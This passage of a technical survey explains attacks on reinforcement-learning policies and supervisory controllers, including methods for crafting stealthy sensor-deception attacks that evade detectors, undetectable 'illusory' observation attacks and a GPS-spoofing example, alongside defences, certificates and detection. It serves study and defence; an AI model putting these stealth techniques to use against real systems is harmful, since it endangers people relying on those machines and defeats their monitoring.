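In the one-step ring game, the value depends on the belief, which assigns probabilities b₁, b₂ and b₃ to the three states. The defender can toss a coin as before, which guarantees 0.5 in every state, or ignore the report and bet on one state, which earns 1 if that state is true and nothing otherwise. The value is therefore max(0.5, b₁, b₂, b₃). Each strategy guarantees a certain payoff in each state, so its overall guarantee is the average of these payoffs weighted by the state probabilities, and the value is the highest such average.

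In longer games there are too many strategies to list, so the solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value at every belief. The lower bound is the best guarantee among the strategies found so far. The solver derives the upper bound from limits it has calculated on the defender's payoff at a set of beliefs. The search then repeats the following steps.

1. Start from the initial belief and use linear programs to solve the game for the next half-step, once with each bound standing in for everything that comes later.
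2. Follow the action and observation that contribute most to the remaining gap between the bounds, counting both how likely they are and how large the gap is after them.
3. Continue until the gap ahead is small enough, then return along the same path and tighten both bounds at every belief on it.

The search ends when the bounds at the initial belief differ by no more than a chosen ε. The strategies that give the two bounds then form an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating.

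The defender can use its half of the solution even though its true belief depends on the attacker's strategy, which it does not know. Each strategy behind the lower bound specifies what to do now and which strategy to continue with after each report. If the defender follows these instructions, the guarantee holds against any permitted attack.

### A game in which memory helps the attacker

Kaplowitz and colleagues first test the solver on a game small enough to solve by hand. The defender begins by choosing A or B. A leads to state 2 or 3 with equal probability, and B leads to state 1 or 2. The attacker then reports the true state or the next one on the ring, and the defender either bets or passes. (It has a third option that is never better than passing.)

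| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Pass | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Without an attacker, the defender bets in state 2 and passes otherwise, and earns 1 on average.

An attacker who remembers the first choice can hide the state completely by always reporting state 3 after A and state 2 after B. The best the defender can then do is bet every time and earn 0 on average.

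A memoryless attacker must treat state 2 the same way after A and after B, but hiding it requires reporting 3 after A and 2 after B. The attacker's best compromise is to make each report half the time, and the defender then earns 0.25. If the defender chooses A, state 2 follows half the time, and the attacker reports it truthfully in half of those cases. Only state 2 can produce a report of 2 after A, so the defender bets and wins 2. Otherwise the defender passes, and loses 1 in the quarter of cases where state 2 is reported as 3. The average is 0.25 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.

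Kaplowitz and colleagues give the value as 0.25 when both players are memoryless and 0 when both have memory. The first value applies when the attacker fixes its reporting rule before the defender responds. A memoryless defender that had to fix its policy first could guarantee only 0. To guarantee 0.25 against a memoryless attacker, the defender needs both randomness and memory. It can choose A or B at random, then bet only if the report is 2 after A or 3 after B. The fall from 0.25 to 0 is therefore due entirely to the attacker's memory.

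### A game in which memory helps the defender

The larger test uses Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. The solver looks 12 decisions ahead, and each decision lasts 30 frames, so the test covers about six seconds of play. With the default settings, the game always starts the same way and a fixed sequence of moves is optimal. A player who follows that sequence does not need to look at the screen, so editing the screen has no effect.

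Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore searched for two starting situations whose screens look almost the same, and made them equally likely. The attacker can make one look like the other by changing its pixels by an average of less than three grey levels.

| | Value |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.857 |
| Attacker, both players memoryless | 0.759 |
| Attacker, both players with memory | 0.817 |

With memory, the defender recovers about 60% of the value it would otherwise lose to the attack, because later screens help it work out which situation it started in. The value with memory is accurate to within about 0.0002, but the value without memory is an approximation. The test also used two starting situations chosen because they are easy to confuse, so it is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

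### Why exact solutions are slow

The table shows how long the solver takes on randomly generated games with four actions. The first four rows are averages over five games, and the last is a single run on one core of a laptop processor.

| Steps ahead | States | Searches from the start | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 6 | under 0.01 s |
| 4 | 743 | 28 | 0.08 s |
| 6 | 12,263 | 257 | 1.5 s |
| 8 | 196,583 | 2,564 | 52 s |
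| 10 | 3.1 million | 18,000 | 37 min |

Kaplowitz and colleagues estimate that looking two more steps ahead multiplies the time by 20 to 30. The time grows this fast because a policy with memory may need a different response to each history, and there are many histories. Four actions already give about a million possible sequences of ten actions, and the reports multiply this further. If the factor stayed at 30, looking 20 steps ahead would take about 1,700 years. For a vehicle that makes ten decisions per second, 20 steps cover only two seconds of driving.

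Some games are much easier to solve than their length suggests. Freeway took only two seconds because many of its histories lead to effectively identical situations, and merging those histories left about 5,000 groups. Searching to a limited depth or estimating values with neural networks could handle longer games, but the answer would no longer be guaranteed to be within ε of an equilibrium.

### Attacks on actions and rewards

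An attacker inside the system may be able to change more than the system's observations. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers four points in each step where an attacker can intervene. The attacker can change the true state, for example by pushing a robot aside. It can also edit the observation, replace the action the system chose, or falsify the reward, which matters if the system learns from its rewards.

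Finding the best attack is again an MDP, even if the attacker can intervene at all four points. The attacker only has to keep track of what has happened so far in the current step. If the number of possible rewards is finite, the size of this MDP is polynomial in the size of the original problem and the defender's policy, so standard methods can solve it efficiently. An attacker who doesn't know the policy can learn a good attack by experimenting. The attacker may also have a goal other than causing the most harm, such as making the system imitate a policy the attacker chooses.

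The defender's problem is a Stackelberg game in which an attacker with several equally good responses chooses the one that is worst for the defender. If the attacker can edit observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard. This holds even for memoryless policies, because planning against a single known attack requires solving a partially observable MDP.

The problem is much easier if the attacker can change states, actions and rewards but not observations, and the system sees its true state. For a task with a fixed number of steps, the defender can work backwards from the last one. In each state, it calculates how the attacker would respond to each possible action and chooses the action with the best result. The attacker sees the chosen action before responding, so randomising gains the defender nothing. The calculation takes polynomial time, whatever the attacker's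 goal. A robot pushed off course can still see where it is and plan from there, which it could not do reliably if its observations were false.

McMahan and colleagues give an example on a 10 × 10 grid. A system has 20 steps to travel from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. The best route takes 18 steps and earns a total of 3. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored regions, and the best route passes through one of them. Editing observations there reduces the total to −100, and replacing actions reduces it to −160. Changing the system's true position reduces it only to 0, because the system detects when it is in lava and leaves at once.

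The best defence is a route that passes between the two unmonitored regions. It also takes 18 steps, so the defence doesn't reduce the system's reward of 3. On a map where every safe route was longer, the designer would have to weigh the detour against the risk of an attack. McMahan and colleagues point out that even an optimal defence may help little against a very powerful attacker, so a system needs better detection to limit what the attacker can do.

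### Several systems at once

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) extends the SA-MDP to a team that shares one reward. In its example, a group of robots must spread out to cover a set of landmarks. Each robot has its own attacker, so the robots may see different false states. They can then head in the wrong direction and leave a landmark uncovered.

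For any fixed set of team policies, a best attack exists, as it does with a single system. But there may be no team policy that is best from every starting state, and there may be no Nash equilibrium either. Han and colleagues require an equilibrium to hold from every starting state, so that no robot or attacker could gain by deviating, whatever the starting state. The robot with three rooms, treated as a team of one, has no such equilibrium because it has no memoryless policy that is best from every room.

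Han and colleagues therefore pursue the less demanding goal of maximising the team's expected value over the possible starting states under the worst attack. They prove that some policy always achieves this maximum when there are finitely many states and actions. Like the single robot's designer, the team's designer must decide how much weight to give each starting state, and a policy that is optimal for one set of weights may do badly from a state the designer thought unlikely.

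## Training learned policies against learned attackers

Exact solvers are already slow on small games, and camera images make the problem far worse. Even at 84 pixels square, with 256 grey levels per pixel, the number of possible images has about 17,000 digits. No solver can store a separate response to each image, let alone to each sequence of images.

Researchers therefore give up on finding the exact equilibrium and represent each player by a *neural network*, a formula with many adjustable weights that turns an observation into an action. They set the weights by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error. The system acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high rewards more likely.

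*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* distinguishes two weaknesses of learned policies. The network may respond very differently to nearly identical inputs, and the policy itself may have a weakness that would remain even if the network were perfect. In a small grid world with no neural network, an attacker who shifted the reported position by one cell repeatedly made an otherwise optimal system run into a trap. A policy with only eight memory states could almost cancel this attack, but a solver calculated that policy against one fixed attacker, and such solvers cannot handle much larger tasks.

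### Taking turns

*Alternating training*, which the same paper introduced in 2021, replaces the fixed attacker with one that learns alongside the defender.

1. Freeze the attacker's network. Run the defender on the false reports and adjust its weights to increase its reward.
2. Freeze the defender's network. The attacker sees the true state and proposes a change to the report, which the program cuts back to the allowed limit. The attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign reversed, and the algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to increase it.
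3. Return to the first step.

Each half is ordinary reinforcement learning, because a frozen opponent is simply part of the environment.

The table shows the 2021 results for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns rewards mainly for moving forward. The attacker could change each number in the observation by up to 0.15. The last column gives the lowest average score under six kinds of attack. The "smoothness penalty", an older method, penalises the network when a small change in the observation causes a large change in its action.

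| Training | Score without attack | Score under worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 | −872 |
| Ordinary, with memory | 5,696 | −513 |
| Smoothness penalty only | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Alternating | 4,894 | 33 |
| Alternating, with memory | 5,612 | 716 |
| Alternating, with memory and smoothness penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 |

A negative score means that the attacker made the robot walk backwards. Memory alone helped the robot little, and alternating training alone did not help much more. The best result came from combining the penalty, which addresses the network's weakness, with training against the learned attacker, which addresses the policy's.

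### Why taking turns can go in circles

Training may not bring the two networks to a Nash equilibrium. In the checking game, for example, the vehicle would learn to check whichever sensor the attacker was falsifying, the attacker would switch to the other one, and the two could repeat this cycle forever. Whenever the designer stops training, the vehicle has a fixed rule that an attacker can exploit, not the 40:60 mix that protects it best. Smaller updates do not necessarily help, because the players can keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it.

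The defender can also overfit to its latest opponent and lose its ability to handle earlier ones. One remedy is to train each player against the average of the other's past behaviour, as in fictitious play. In the checking game, the vehicle would still switch between choices, but their long-run frequencies would approach 40:60.

### Keeping a population

The method in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adapts the policy space response oracles algorithm and keeps all the old opponents instead of averaging them.

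1. Start with a few policies and a few attackers. Run every policy against every attacker and enter the average scores in a table.
2. Solve the table as a matrix game, which gives a mix of policies for the defender and a mix of attackers for the other side.
3. Train a new policy against attackers drawn from the attackers' mix, and a new attacker against policies drawn from the defender's mix.
4. Add both to the population, fill in the missing scores and solve the table again. Stop when the newcomers no longer improve on the current mixes.

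In the checking game, suppose the population starts with a vehicle that checks the camera and an attacker who falsifies the camera. The attacker's best response is to falsify the GPS, so that strategy is added to the population. The vehicle's best response to that is to check the GPS, which is added next. The table now contains the whole game, its solution is the 40:60 mix, and no new strategy can do better. Keeping the old strategies prevents the endless switching, because the vehicle has to do well against both attackers at once.

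Liang and colleagues prove that their method converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if the task has a fixed number of steps and the players have a finite set of actions. The proof does not cover their experiments, which use robots whose movements vary continuously. Convergence can also take exponentially long, since in the worst case the population must include every possible strategy. Even with four actions and ten observations, there are about a million memoryless policies that do not randomise. If the training in step 3 misses a good response, such as a strong attack, the population can appear to be in equilibrium when it is not.

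### How the limits on the attacker shape the result

In most of this research, the attacker may choose an unrelated false report at every step. Liang and colleagues compare this to a wind that blows hard to the southeast and then, a moment later, to the northwest. A policy that prepares for such attacks may be needlessly cautious. They therefore add a second limit. If pₜ is the change to the observation at step t, the attacker must satisfy

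‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ − pₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ε̄.

They usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε. With ε = 0.15, the attacker then needs ten steps to move a reading from 0.15 too high to 0.15 too low.

One earlier method produced a robot that stayed upright under attacks without the second limit but tended to fall to one side under attacks with it. The attackers without the second limit must have missed some of the most harmful attacks, since every attack that satisfies both limits was also available to them. Liang and colleagues suggest that a smaller set of options makes good attacks easier to find. In their experiments on five simulated robots, policies produced by population training withstood both kinds of attack better than those produced by earlier methods.

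An attacker may also want to avoid detection. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, limit the statistical difference between what the system observes with and without an attack. The limit is

KL(normal ‖ attacked) ≤ ε,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of observations and actions over a whole run. If it is zero, even a perfect detector can only guess.

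In their example, a system starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, and must choose the action that suits the state. Without an attack, it earns 1 on average. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the system then sees A twice as often as B, which gives the attack away. To stay undetectable, the attacker always reports A as B but reports B as A only half the time. The system then sees A a third of the time, as usual, and earns 1/6. (Rewards of 2 for the right action in A, 0.5 for the right action in B and nothing for a wrong action would give these figures.)

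The attacker in the moving ring example, who tosses a coin once and then either always lies or never lies, is undetectable in the same sense. Both attacks rely on chance, because any false report would be detectable if the starting state were known and everything after it were predictable.

Franzmeyer and colleagues found that learned attacks of this kind were much harder for automated detectors to notice, and a small study suggested the same for people. They recommend better detectors but doubt that software alone will be enough, so they also call for protecting the hardware and the wider system. One secure sensor can make a large difference, because the attacker then has to make the false reports agree with a reading it cannot edit.

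Attacks on camera images are usually limited in how much they can change each pixel. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that recent defences look strong largely because attacks under this limit can barely alter what an image shows. In a driving simulator, changes of up to 15 grey levels out of 255 added visible noise but left the pedestrians on the crossing. Their attack instead uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce realistic views that fit the preceding frames but change the meaning of the scene, for example by removing the pedestrians.

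These attacks reduced the total reward by more than half in several environments and broke every defence that Sun and colleagues tested. The test assumes a powerful attacker who knows the policy and its defences and sees the true state in real time. Even so, there is no reason to expect a policy trained against small pixel changes to cope with a missing pedestrian, which is far outside the range of false reports used in its training. Sun and colleagues also consider alternating and population training to need too much computation to extend to images, so these methods cannot yet be used to train against such changes.

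### Using the defender's own estimates

Alternating training takes many trial runs because each player needs its own. The attacker must also learn from the current defender, so old experience is hard to reuse. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) avoids training a separate attacker. Because the game is zero-sum, a defender that already estimates the value of each action can use the same estimates to work out which false report would hurt it most.

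This *virtual* attacker does not always choose the worst report. In one version, it chooses report ŝ in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(−V(s, ŝ)/α),

where V(s, ŝ) is roughly the value the defender can expect if it acts on ŝ when the true state is s. Suppose there are two possible reports, with values of 10 and 8. With α = 1, the attacker chooses the more harmful one 88% of the time, and with α = 10 only 55% of the time.

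The table gives the average score without an attack, followed by the lowest average under eight kinds of attack. All three columns use the same learning algorithm for the defender. The limit is again the largest change allowed to any number in the observation.

| Robot | Limit | Ordinary | Alternating | Virtual attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 10,985 / −51 | 7,487 / 1,823 | 5,881 / 3,584 |
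| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,359 / 3,198 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 5,866 / 337 | 3,493 / 1,343 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,351 / −354 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

Training with the virtual attacker took 0.5 to 3 million trial steps, the same as ordinary training, while alternating training took 5.5 to 13 million. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that alternating training does worse because it reaches the equilibrium only if the two networks learn at well-matched speeds. Learning is more stable when the attacker chooses harmful reports often, but not always.

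The virtual attacker was not the best method on every task. The methods hardly differed on Hopper, because even policies trained the ordinary way withstood the attacks. On Walker2d, the smoothness penalty alone kept a score of 5,180. On Ant, an older learning algorithm with the same penalty kept 3,196, though it needed 10 million steps. A second version of the virtual attacker, which mixes the worst report with random ones, did better on HalfCheetah (4,647) and worse on Ant (1,487). Each figure comes from 20 runs of one policy, the median performer among several trained.

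### Does worst-case training make policies timid?

The HalfCheetah results illustrate a common objection to this kind of training. Training against the virtual attacker lowered the robot's score by 46% when there was no attack. If only the average score matters, the ordinary policy is better unless attacks occur in more than 58% of runs. For most systems, attacks are much rarer than that.

The score in this calculation measures how well the robot runs, but a real failure may cause far more harm than a lost run. The calculation also treats the frequency of attacks as fixed, although a policy that is easy to defeat attracts attackers. Robustness does not always lower the score when there is no attack. On Ant, the policy trained against the virtual attacker scored slightly higher than the ordinary one under that condition.

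Overly cautious policies often result from training against an attacker that is too strong. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) observed this in a simulated car that had to keep or change lanes. Their attacker disturbed the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum values and left its sensors alone. When the game was zero-sum, some policies became too cautious, and others failed early in training and never recovered. The attacker also nearly always used the maximum disturbance, so the car learned to handle little else.

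The researchers made the attacker only partly hostile. It earns the negative of the car's reward plus a bonus whenever its disturbance stays below the maximum. While the car drives badly, a weak disturbance does almost as much harm as a strong one, so the attacker keeps its disturbances weak to earn the bonus. As the car improves, stronger disturbances become worthwhile. Combined with training against averaged opponents, this produced a car that never crashed in tests with extreme random disturbances or a newly trained attacker. Most of the other game-based methods were less safe and less efficient than ordinary training.

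Nakanishi and colleagues had the same problem on Ant. Training failed when the robot collected all its experience under attack, but generally worked well when it collected only half of it that way.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the attacker's strength to the situation. Their example is a narrow bridge. A system can recover from large errors in open terrain, but if the attacker can hide everything on the bridge, no amount of training will get the system across. If there is another route, it should learn to take it. If there isn't, the attack must be weak enough for the system to learn to cross. Schott and colleagues therefore require every attack to leave at least

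Q_worst + α(Q_clean − Q_worst)

within reach of a policy adapted to it. Here Q_clean is the best achievable value of an action without an attack, Q_worst is its value under the strongest attack, and α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a system can choose among three routes, and α is 0.6.

| Route | No attack | Strongest attack | Value with α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 20 | 68 |
| Slightly longer | 90 | 40 | 70 |
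| Very long | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Ordinary training chooses the short route and pure worst-case training chooses the very long one. With α = 0.6, the system accepts the small detour but not the large one. (This assumes that the attacker uses its full allowance on every route.)

Schott and colleagues tested the idea on HalfCheetah, starting from a policy that could already run well. They usually limited the combined size of the changes to the observation's 17 numbers to 0.3, but occasionally allowed up to 0.5. For comparison, changing every number by 0.15, as in the earlier table, gives a combined size of about 0.62. After 30 million steps, values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. Policies trained against attacks of one fixed strength did well at that strength but not at much higher or lower ones. Training against random strengths gave broader protection, but the policy with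 α = 0.6 scored higher at every strength tested and without an attack. These results support the idea, but they cover only one robot, with three training runs per setting, so they don't show how widely it applies.

### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

All the attacked scores so far were measured under particular attacks. In the tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, one earlier method scored at least 896 on Ant under seven of the eight attacks but −637 under the eighth. An untried attack may do even more harm, so the lowest score under the attacks tried is only an upper limit on what the policy can guarantee. A *certificate* gives a lower limit, a score that no permitted attack can push the policy below.

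Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, calculate such certificates in three steps.

1. Add random noise to every observation before the policy uses it. A small shift by the attacker then changes only how probable each noisy observation is.
2. Limit this change. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the attacker shifts the observation by at most ε, the probability of any event changes by at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
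3. Run the policy many times without an attack, and find the lowest average result that is possible after a change of this size. Then subtract a margin for sampling error, so that the certificate holds with 99% confidence.

Suppose a spacecraft lands safely in 90% of runs with noise of σ = 0.05. Ignoring the margin, the certificates are as follows.

| Attacker's limit ε | Largest change in probability | Guaranteed safe landings |
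|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 20 points | 70% |
| 0.05 | 38 points | 52% |
| 0.1 | 68 points | 22% |

These guarantees cover every attack within the limit, including those nobody has thought of. More noise would make the guarantees less sensitive to the attacker, but the policy would land less reliably even without an attack.

The limit in this method applies to the whole task, not to each step, and the derivation assumes that the attacker uses all of it on the first observation. This makes the certificates weaker than they may sound. Changing one number by 0.05 at each of 400 steps has a combined Euclidean size of 1, the top of the range that Li and colleagues tested. Other methods certify single decisions. One that Li and colleagues review, by Lütjens and colleagues (2020), calculates the lowest value each action could have given the possible errors in the observation, and chooses the action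 with the highest such value.

Li and colleagues also ask whether more cautious training improves the certificate. They replace the average total reward R with

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where E denotes the average and β is negative. For small β, this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, so it penalises unpredictable results. With β = −0.4, an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth only about 1.7. A policy that always earns 4 is then preferable, although its average is lower.

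In a simulated lunar landing, certificates for the average reward improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, and got worse at −0.8. They rose and fell similarly in a pole-balancing task and in a problem about when to repair a machine that gradually wears out. A repair costs 2 before the machine breaks down and 5 afterwards, and the best policy is to repair it once the wear reaches a certain level. A moderately cautious policy sets this level lower, so it is more likely to make the same decision if the attacker falsifies the reading. A very cautious policy repairs the machine so early that the extra repairs cost more than the added safety is worth.

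## Logical controllers whose sensor events are deleted, inserted or jammed

Many machines follow explicit rules, such as closing a valve when a tank is full. If such a machine has finitely many states, a computer can search through every way an attacker might tamper with its sensor reports and determine whether an undetectable attack exists. A certificate for a learned policy relies on random trials instead, because nobody can check how a neural network responds to every possible observation.

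### A supervisor for a water tank

*Supervisory control*, which Ramadge and Wonham introduced in the 1980s, treats a machine as a *discrete event system*, which is always in one of a finite number of states and moves between them when events occur. Its controller, the *supervisor*, is an *automaton*, which also has a finite number of states. The events it observes change its state, and its state determines which events it permits. The supervisor can forbid *controllable* events, such as a valve opening, but not *uncontrollable* ones, such as the water reaching a certain level.

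As an example, a tank takes in water in batches, and each batch is a controllable event, *pour*. A sensor reports *high* when the water reaches a mark near the top, and *low* when it has drained below the mark again. If another batch arrives while the water is at the mark, the tank overflows. The supervisor has two states, "open", which permits *pour*, and "closed", which forbids it. A report of *high* switches the supervisor from open to closed, and a report of *low* switches it back.

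Suppose an attacker deletes the report of *high*. The supervisor stays in its open state while the water is at the mark, so its rules require it to permit the next batch. The tank overflows even though the sensor, the supervisor and the valve all worked as designed.

### Searching for every stealthy attack

*Synthesis of Sensor Deception Attacks at the Supervisory Layer of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for finding such attacks. It assumes a worst-case attacker who knows exactly how the machine and the supervisor work and sees every event that the supervisor can observe. The attacker can falsify only certain events, called *compromised* events. An *edit function* specifies what the attacker does after each new event, given everything the attacker has seen and done so far.

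1. If the event is not compromised, the attacker has to let it through.
2. If the event is compromised, the attacker can let it through or delete it.
3. In both cases, the attacker can then insert any number of false compromised events.

An attacker can replace a true report with a false one by deleting one event and inserting another. The attacker wants to bring the machine into a *critical state*, such as an overflow or a collision, while remaining *stealthy*. An attack is stealthy if the supervisor receives only sequences of reports that could occur without an attack. Any other sequence sets off an alarm.

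The method represents the game as a graph with two alternating kinds of node. At the first kind, the supervisor permits events according to fixed rules, so it has only one possible move. At the second, the machine or the attacker produces the next event. Each node records the supervisor's state and the attacker's estimate of which states the machine could be in. The attacker tries to create a mismatch between the two.

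| Tank | Supervisor | How this arises |
|---|---|---|
| Below the mark | Open | Starting position |
| At the mark | Closed | The report of *high* gets through |
| At the mark | Open | The attacker deletes *high*, or lets it through and inserts a false *low* |
| Overflowing | Open | Another batch arrives after this mismatch |

A computer builds the graph by following every possible event from the starting position. It stops exploring a branch when the alarm goes off or when the attacker knows that the machine has reached a critical state. If the attacker can observe every event, the graph has at most 2 × |X| × |Q| nodes, where |X| is the number of machine states and |Q| the number of supervisor states, including one for the alarm. With 20 machine states and 10 supervisor states, the limit is 400 nodes. If some events are unobservable, the attacker must track sets of possible machine states,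 and the limit rises to 2^(|X|+1) × |Q|, or about 21 million nodes in the same example.

The computer then prunes the graph to leave only stealthy attacks. It first removes every node where the alarm goes off. It then removes every node from which an event the attacker cannot edit could lead to a removed node, and repeats this step until no such nodes remain. This is itself a supervisory control problem in which the attacker is the supervisor, the attacker's edits are the controllable events, and the alarm is the outcome to avoid.

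Applied to the tank, pruning gives a result that a designer might not expect.

| Compromised reports | Is there a stealthy attack? |
|---|---|
| Only *high* | No. If the water drains after the attacker deletes *high*, the supervisor receives *low* without an earlier *high*, which sets off the alarm. |
| Only *low* | Yes. The attacker inserts a false *low* after *high*, and deletes the real *low* if the water drains before the next batch. |
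| Both | Yes. Either attack works. |

The report of *low* therefore needs more protection than the report of *high*, even though *high* closes the inlet. Despite the result in the first row, an attacker willing to risk an alarm can still delete *high*, and if the next batch arrives before the water drains, the tank overflows without warning. The method looks for attacks that are certain to stay hidden, so it can miss those that only sometimes stay hidden.

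### How much time the attacker has

The attacker's options also depend on how quickly the machine reacts. Suppose an attack needs two false reports, and a genuine report between them would set off the alarm. The attack is stealthy only if the attacker can insert both before the machine does anything.

Meira-Góes and colleagues therefore analyse several types of attacker. An *unbounded* attacker can make any number of insertions before the machine reacts. A *bounded* attacker can make only a fixed number, so each node also has to record how many edits the attacker has already made. With an *interruptible* attacker, the machine may react after any single insertion, so the attack has to remain stealthy at every step, and pruning also removes nodes at which the attacker would have to act before the machine does.

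For each type, the pruned graph contains every stealthy attack. The attacker can find such an attack by taking the shortest path to a critical state and adding a response to anything else the machine might do on the way. An attack is *strong* if the attacker can at some point be certain that the machine has reached a critical state, and *weak* if the attacker may be left unsure. A designer has to prevent both, but the distinction matters to an attacker who wants to stop once the damage is done.

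### Building a resilient supervisor

A designer can use the same graph to test a supervisor. If no critical state remains after pruning, the supervisor is safe from stealthy attacks of that type. Building a resilient supervisor is harder because the supervisor's decisions are no longer fixed. The usual approach, as Udupa and colleagues describe it, is to add the attacker's possible edits to the model of the machine and then look for a supervisor that works for this larger model.

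In the tank example, the supervisor must forbid *pour* after every sequence of reports that the attacker could produce while the water is at the mark. If the attacker can insert *low*, the water may still be at the mark after any number of *low* reports, so a safe supervisor could never reopen the inlet after closing it. The designer would have to protect the report of *low* or add a second sensor to confirm it.

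According to *Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems for Small Language Under Cyber Attacks* (2025), researchers have reduced the search for a robust supervisor to an ordinary supervisory control problem, even when an attacker falsifies both sensor readings and commands. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) uses a similar reduction to return a machine to a chosen set of states after an actuator attack.

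A supervisor that never opens the inlet is safe from every sensor attack, but it makes the tank useless. Researchers therefore look for a supervisor that is both safe and *nonblocking*, meaning that the machine can always still complete its task.

*On Decidability of Existence of Nonblocking Supervisors Resilient to Smart Sensor Attacks* (Su, 2020) illustrates the problem with a prank on a driverless car. Bob's car is taking him to his office by the shortest route, which requires a right turn followed by two left turns. His friend Peter knows the route because he owns the same model of navigator. Peter spoofs the GPS signal so that the car makes each turn at the wrong junction and ends up where Peter wants it. The navigator gives the correct commands in the correct order, and the positions it receives fit the planned route. Another route to the office, with a left turn followed by a right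 turn, is resilient because Peter cannot use false positions to bring the car to his chosen place by those two turns without being detected.

Su proves that a stealthy attack exists exactly when there is what he calls a *risky pair*. The pair consists of a harmful sequence of events and a false sequence of reports that looks normal and leads the supervisor to permit the harmful one. In the tank, the harmful sequence is *high* followed by *pour*, and the false one is *pour* alone. To build a resilient supervisor, his method removes everything that could form a risky pair from the behaviour the supervisor may allow, then looks for a nonblocking supervisor in what is left.

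Su's main result is that the existence of a resilient nonblocking supervisor is *decidable*. An algorithm can always determine in finite time whether one exists, and it constructs the supervisor if so. Earlier algorithms, including the one in *Supervisor Synthesis to Thwart Cyber Attack with Bounded Sensor Reading Alterations* (2016), could fail to find a resilient supervisor even when one existed. The result covers attackers who replace each report with a limited number of false ones and whose strategy a finite automaton can carry out. It assumes that the attacker can falsify every observable event. If some events are tamper-proof, the theory applies only if the designer counts every departure from the permitted behaviour as damage.

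A decidable problem may still be impractical to solve. Even checking whether a given supervisor can be attacked may take time proportional to 2^(|G||S||D|), where |G|, |S| and |D| are the numbers of states needed to describe the machine, the supervisor and the harmful sequences. With three states each, this factor is about 134 million. Su does not address how to make the search for a resilient supervisor efficient.

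### Detecting attacks by their probability

If no resilient supervisor exists, the designer may still be able to detect an attack in time. A detector that raises an alarm only after an impossible sequence of sensor reports will miss every stealthy attack. *Enhancing sensor attack detection in supervisory control systems modeled by probabilistic automata* (Fahim, Oliveira and Meira-Góes, 2025) shows how to detect attacks that produce possible but improbable sequences.

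In the paper's example, an autonomous car follows a manually driven one at a distance of 2 units. At each step, the distance shrinks by 1 with probability 10%, grows by 1 with probability 10%, and otherwise stays the same. The cars collide if the distance reaches 0, so when it is 1, the supervisor forbids the autonomous car from moving closer. The distance then grows with probability 1/9 and otherwise stays the same.

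The attacker waits until the distance is 1, then inserts a false report that it has grown to 2. The supervisor then lets the car move closer, and the cars may collide. The false report looks normal because the distance sometimes does grow.

To measure how strongly the reports point to an attack, Fahim and colleagues define the *detection level*

P_attack / (P_attack + P_normal).

P_attack is the probability of the true events in the attacked system, and P_normal is the probability that the supervisor would receive the same reports in normal operation. Suppose the distance stays the same once and then shrinks, which has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the attacker then inserts the false report. In normal operation, all three reports would occur with probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 1/9, or about 0.009. The detection level is therefore 0.9. All the evidence of an attack comes from the false report,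 which the attacker always sends at this point but which would be true only one time in nine.

The detector has to decide before the machine is in a critical state, so Fahim and colleagues calculate the detection level at the first moment when one more permitted event could cause a collision. They then find the lowest such level over all the attacks in their model. In the example it is 0.9, even if the attacker waits until the second time the cars are close. Their earlier method checked each attack strategy separately. The new one combines the normal and the attacked system in a single graph, weights each step by how its probability differs between the two, and finds the shortest path to a point where the detector must decide. This takes polynomial time in the size of the models.

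A detection level of 0.9 assumes that an attack and normal operation are equally likely beforehand, so an alarm is not necessarily right 90% of the time. If only 1% of trips are under attack, the same reports raise the probability of an attack to only about 8%. As with spoofed GPS messages, the detector needs a prior probability of attack. The method considers only attackers who do not randomise. An attacker who inserted the false report only occasionally would leave weaker evidence, much as some attacks on learned policies escape detection by falsifying inputs only part of the time.

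### Hiding a sensor from the attacker

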